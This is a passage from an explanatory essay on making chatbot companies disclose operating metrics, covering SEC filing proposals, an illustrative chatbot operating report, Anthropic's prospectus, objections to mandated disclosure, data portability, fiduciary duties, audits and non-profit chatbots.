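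The comparison is imperfect because a dollar means the same thing in every company, while companies can define a "request" differently. If an AI agent books a holiday in ten steps and shows one advert, one company could count a single request and report an advert rate of 100%, while another could count ten requests and report 10%. The AI Disclosures Project, which O'Reilly and Strauss run, acknowledged after its first year that it had not got very far with a standard language for such a new technology. Accountants were also slow to develop standards, and did not centralise the work in a single board until 1973.

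### What annual reports leave out

Strauss, O'Reilly, Mazzucato and Josh Ryan-Collins first made this case about Big Tech in their 2021 report *Crouching tiger, hidden dragons*, which argued that the rules for annual reports help these companies conceal their market power. American accounting rules require a company to divide its results into segments, roughly as its chief executive views the business, and use financial tests to decide which segments it must show separately. A company can therefore report a free product with a billion users only as part of a larger segment. Google bought YouTube in 2006, but its parent company did not publish YouTube's advertising revenue until 2020, by which time it was $15 billion a year.

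Companies can also stop publishing figures that no rule requires. In 2024, Meta stopped reporting Facebook's daily and monthly users, and it now gives a combined figure for people who use any of its apps. Some of the most revealing operating metrics became public only because the government sued. They include Meta's finding that adverts reduced the time people spent on its platform, and Google's finding that it could make search worse without losing revenue.

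Rock asks for separate figures for each product line, partly so that regulators can follow a company's behaviour in individual markets. A company-wide average can hide a decline in one market. Suppose programmers send 60% of the requests a company receives and get correct answers 80% of the time, while chatbot users send the other 40% and get correct answers 70% of the time. The average is 76%. If the rate rises to 86% for programmers and falls to 64% for chatbot users, the average rises to 77.2%.

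### The proposal for securities law

Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, apply the idea to the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. A listed company must file an annual report, called Form 10-K. It must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of certain important events, such as a bankruptcy. In 2023 the SEC added an item to Form 8-K for serious cybersecurity incidents and a matching section to the annual report. Strauss and colleagues want something similar for AI:

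1. The SEC would publish guidance on which AI risks and activities are material, meaning important enough that companies must disclose them.
2. Form 8-K would get an item for AI incidents, such as a major outage or an error that forces a company to compensate many customers.
3. The annual report would get a standing section on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, how it tests and releases changes, and which suppliers it depends on. Standard machine-readable tags would let analysts compare companies.
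4. The SEC would prosecute "AI washing", or false and exaggerated claims about AI.
5. Congress or the SEC would close the loopholes that let very large companies stay private.

Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, American courts consider both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be, so a 5% chance of losing $2 billion could matter as much as a certain loss of $100 million.

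The new 8-K item would apply only when an AI failure had a meaningful effect on the business, not merely when a model changed. This leaves out many of the declines that users complain about. If the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 had cost Anthropic $50 million, the loss would have been about 0.4% of its second-quarter revenue. An investor could reasonably have ignored that, even though the faults mattered to programmers who lost weeks of work.

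Strauss and colleagues also list warning signs that should make a company consider filing a report. These include unusual movements in daily users, time spent, harmful answers or clicks on adverts, and changes to an AI system's objective. OpenAI's decision to train GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings would probably have qualified as a change of objective. But a warning sign only starts a discussion inside the company, which the public may never hear about.

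Their evidence that the present rules fall short comes from 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. An AI model classified 4,952 as positive in tone, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral, so about two-thirds of the filings it could classify were positive. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet made fewer than 70 of the filings between them. These figures do not prove that companies concealed bad news, because nobody knows how many reportable incidents there were. Companies put most AI-related events under a voluntary catch-all item, which is stronger evidence because it suggests they were unsure what they had to report.

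Enforcement could help users because it also covers what companies say about quality. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. A chatbot company would run a similar risk if it told investors that its chatbot's answers were as good as ever when its own tests showed a clear decline.

### An operating report for a chatbot

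Strauss and colleagues wrote their proposal for companies in general, so it has no figures specific to a chatbot. The table shows a possible set of figures, with invented numbers for a free version that carries adverts. The last two rows use the same test for the free and paid versions.

| Measure | Decline it could reveal | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers carrying adverts | More space sold to advertisers | 10% | 15% |
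| Advert revenue per user | Steering users towards what pays | $0.40 | $0.99 |
| Time spent per day | Tuning for engagement | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Answers per user | Tuning for engagement | 200 | 220 |
| Share of requests sent to cheaper models | Weaker answers to save money | 70% | 85% |
| Measures used to choose between versions | Flattery and other tuning for approval | Accuracy, return visits | Thumbs-up ratings, return visits |
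| Hard questions answered correctly, free version | Less accurate answers | 70% | 66% |
| Hard questions answered correctly, paid version | A free version kept deliberately worse | 80% | 82% |

The figures are more useful together than separately. If each answer carries at most one advert, the average user saw 20 adverts in the first quarter and 33 in the second. Revenue per advert therefore rose from 2 cents to 3. The increase in revenue per user breaks down as

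0.99 / 0.40 = 1.1 × 1.5 × 1.5,

where the factors are the growth in answers per user, in the share of answers with adverts, and in revenue per advert. The last factor could reflect better matching of adverts to users, higher demand from advertisers or answers that push people towards buying. An auditor would know to look there first.

Sending more requests to a cheaper model is harmless if that model has improved enough. Here the free version's score fell by four points at the same time, so the change was probably not harmless. The gap between the two versions also grew from 10 points to 16, and the company stopped using accuracy to choose between versions. Any one of these changes could have an innocent explanation, but together they would justify asking the company difficult questions.

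Such a report would still miss a lot. An accidental fault would appear only if it lasted long enough to lower a quarterly score. A chatbot that harmed 2% of its users and served the rest well could have excellent average scores.

### Anthropic's prospectus as a test

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026, it had to disclose far more than when it was private. Its prospectus covers costs in detail. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that computing costs fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company earns its money from metered usage and subscriptions, without adverts. According to Franzen, metered usage provided 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) notes that more than 80% of current revenue comes from models no more than six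 months old.

The prospectus contains much less about the quality of the products. In *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026), Rijo calls the claimed 40% reduction one of the document's few concrete product figures. A company that charges per token earns more when its model uses more tokens than a task needs, so Anthropic's metered customers need to know how much a finished task costs them. However, the 40% is an average across customers and comes from the company itself.

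Anthropic also warns investors about invented answers, changing usage limits and the retirement of models that customers rely on. These risk factors cover what might happen, but not how often Anthropic changed its limits last year or how many people the changes affected. Mowshowitz describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate, although he adds that the important parts still matter.

Mowshowitz also reports that some readers suspected Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results, which were missing from the October version. He thought 26 days had been too little time to prepare them to the required standard. The company added the results a week later, including the return to an operating loss, which a private company could have kept to itself.

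The table compares the prospectus with what OpenAI has chosen to publish. "Apparently none" means that published accounts of the prospectus mention no such figure.

| Measure | Anthropic's prospectus | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers carrying adverts | Not applicable | Not published |
| Advert revenue per user | Not applicable | A total run rate, about $1 per weekly user |
| Time spent | Apparently none | No regular figure |
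| Requests sent to cheaper models | Apparently none | Not published |
| Measures used to choose between versions | Apparently none | Partial, after the GPT-4o update |
| Quality by price tier | Apparently none | Factual errors for Luna and Sol |

OpenAI does better on the last two rows, even though it is private. But it published its account of the GPT-4o update after a public failure and its comparison of Luna and Sol when it launched a new product, and it could stop making either kind of disclosure at any time.

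OpenAI also does not have to publish accounts, and its quarterly losses are known only because journalists saw internal documents. Strauss and colleagues blame the 2012 JOBS Act for making it easier for companies of this size to stay private. A company used to have to start reporting once it had 500 shareholders on its books. The law raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who are not wealthy or high-earning enough to count as "accredited" investors. The count excludes employees who receive shares as pay, and it treats an investment vehicle as one shareholder however many people put money into it.

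Suppose a company has 300 direct investors and 50 investment vehicles with 60 accredited investors each. Under the present rule, it has 350 shareholders. Strauss and colleagues propose that the SEC look through the vehicles and count the investors in them, which would bring the total to 3,300 and require the company to report. They also want to limit how much a company can raise privately before it must report, for example to $1 billion over its lifetime.

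The issue may soon matter less for OpenAI. Michael Parekh writes in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that the company had filed a confidential draft prospectus by June 2026, and he expects it to list its shares in 2027. American law already forbids OpenAI from deceiving its investors, but that ban does not require it to tell the public anything.

### Objections

Companies will object that operating metrics are trade secrets. A rival that knew how many requests OpenAI sent to a small model could estimate OpenAI's costs and undercut it. O'Reilly accepts that some metrics are secret, so he would give those only to auditors. A company could also publish a range, such as "80% to 90%", or report with a delay. The harm from disclosure is real but may be smaller than companies fear. Parekh expects OpenAI to consider Anthropic's published margins when setting its prices, which would hurt Anthropic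 and help customers.

Managers may also improve a published number without improving the product. A company criticised for routing too many requests to a cheaper model could remove the router and lower the main model's reasoning effort. Its routing figure would fall to zero while the answers got worse. A company could also move adverts into sponsored agents to make the share of answers with adverts look smaller. The best defence is to publish measures that are hard to manipulate together, such as the computing power used per answer and quality on private test questions. In its guidance, the SEC already expects companies to explain how they calculate their metrics and to disclose important changes in the method. Both safeguards would make manipulation easier to spot, though they wouldn't stop a determined company.

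Reporting is also relatively expensive for small companies. If it cost $400,000 a year, it would take 4% of the revenue of a start-up that earned $10 million, but only 0.001% of OpenAI's revenue at its present rate of $40 billion a year. This expense could leave users with fewer alternatives to the largest chatbots. A threshold based on the number of users would avoid most of the problem. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, reserves its strictest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

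Investors may like what harms users, which is a more awkward problem for a scheme built on securities law. The invented report above might delight an investor, because revenue per user rose by almost 150%, people spent more time with the chatbot and cheaper models handled more of the work. Publishing those numbers could push up the share price and reward managers for making the product worse. If rival companies also had to publish time spent, they might start competing to increase it.

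Investors care about quality when customers can leave. If Anthropic earns more than 80% of its revenue from models released in the past six months, its shareholders have good reason to worry about a disappointing release. They have much less reason to worry about a decline that free users do not notice. Regulators and journalists could use the figures reported to investors for different purposes, but only if they cover quality as well as revenue and engagement. The law would have to require quality figures for the users' sake, because a rule that requires only what matters to investors may leave quality out.

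The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the most general objection in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that mandated disclosure is among the most common and least successful forms of regulation. People facing an unfamiliar and complicated decision often do not read, understand or use the information. Disclosures also compete with each other for attention. Lawmakers like disclosure because it is cheap and few people oppose it, so they add more when it fails and may neglect measures that would work better.

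The experiments on advert labels and flattery warnings largely support Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism. The criticism applies less to operating metrics, because most users would never need to read them. A few analysts, reporters and officials could read them as part of their jobs, and one reader might be enough to expose a problem. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about lawmakers applies fully. A government that made chatbot companies publish 50 metrics could claim to have dealt with the problem, even if nobody had the power to act on them.

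### Making it easier to leave

Users can act on bad news if they can move to a rival without losing much. Rock suggests requiring interoperability, the ability of competing services to work together. He cites the American telephone monopoly AT&T. After the government broke it up, the regional companies that replaced it had to let other companies connect to their networks and offer rival services.

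For chatbots, a first step would be data portability, which lets users take their saved memories, past conversations and settings to another service. European data protection law already gives people a right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided. The right generally does not cover what a company has inferred about them, and those inferences may be much of what makes a chatbot's memory useful. For portability to work, a rival service must also be able to read and interpret the exported data.

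In the worked model of a subscription, cutting quality was profitable when one in five of the users who noticed left, but not when half did. Portability could raise the share who leave by that much, but it does nothing for people who do not notice. A user's exported memories could also reveal a great deal about their family and friends if they reached the wrong company.

The AI Disclosures Project has moved in this direction. O'Reilly's colleagues write that they now see technical protocols, the shared rules by which programs exchange data, as a way to build disclosure into the market. For example, the standard field for paid results that Pouryousef and colleagues proposed would reach every AI agent that used the protocol, and nobody would need to read an annual report to get the information.

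### A duty of loyalty

Another approach is to require a chatbot company to act in its users' interests, as the law requires of doctors, lawyers and many financial advisers. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold sensitive data about people as "information fiduciaries", with duties of this kind. A company would clearly breach such a duty if its chatbot recommended an inferior laptop to earn a higher commission, but probably not if it showed a labelled advert below an honest answer. Flattery is harder to judge because many users want it and will say so.

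Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that the directors of an American company already owe duties to its shareholders, and doubted that a company whose profits depend on advertising could also be loyal to its users. A judge might well adopt a weak version of the duty that did not require the company to change its business model.

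As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This allows its directors to turn down profitable adverts, but gives users little protection if the directors accept them, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, call such structures "accountability shields" in practice, though they wrote before Anthropic's listing made it subject to the SEC's reporting rules.

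Enforcing a duty of loyalty would also require evidence. To decide whether a company had put its own interests first, a court would want to know which versions the company tested, what it measured and why it chose the one it released. The operating report would give a claimant a starting point for gathering that evidence.

### Outside audits

An auditor with access to a company's systems could check much of what outsiders cannot. The auditor could compare the published routing figure with server logs, read the release decisions, and run the chatbot with and without advertising data to see whether the answers changed. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a sign that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company even if its rivals do not. Those evaluators would focus mainly on safety, but similar access would let an auditor examine commercial influence.

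Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, who may not want to lose a client. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001, and Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors. AI auditors would probably need similar oversight. Franzen reports that some of Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators leave Anthropic with unlimited liability for certain third-party claims, so AI audits may also be expensive to insure.

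### Non-profit and public chatbots

A service that does not need a profit has no reason to sell influence. Rock's model is Wikipedia, where volunteers write the articles and anyone can see the full history of each page. He accepts that not every company can be a non-profit funded by donations, and chatbots are harder to fund this way because every answer costs money. Each free user cost OpenAI approximately $4.50 in 2025. At that rate, 100 million users would cost $450 million a year, while the foundation that runs Wikipedia spends roughly $200 million.

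A non-profit could avoid the cost of training its own model by using a free one, such as Apertus, an open-weight model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025. It would still have to pay for computing, and its chatbot would probably be weaker than the best commercial ones. Public funding also carries a risk, because the government may want a say in the chatbot's answers about politics.

Non-profit ownership is not enough to remove these incentives either. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, which still sells adverts and set its staff a target for daily users. Whether the chatbot itself has to earn money matters more. A modest chatbot that didn't have to could be useful even to people who never chose it, because it would put the same kind of pressure on commercial chatbots as open-weight models do.
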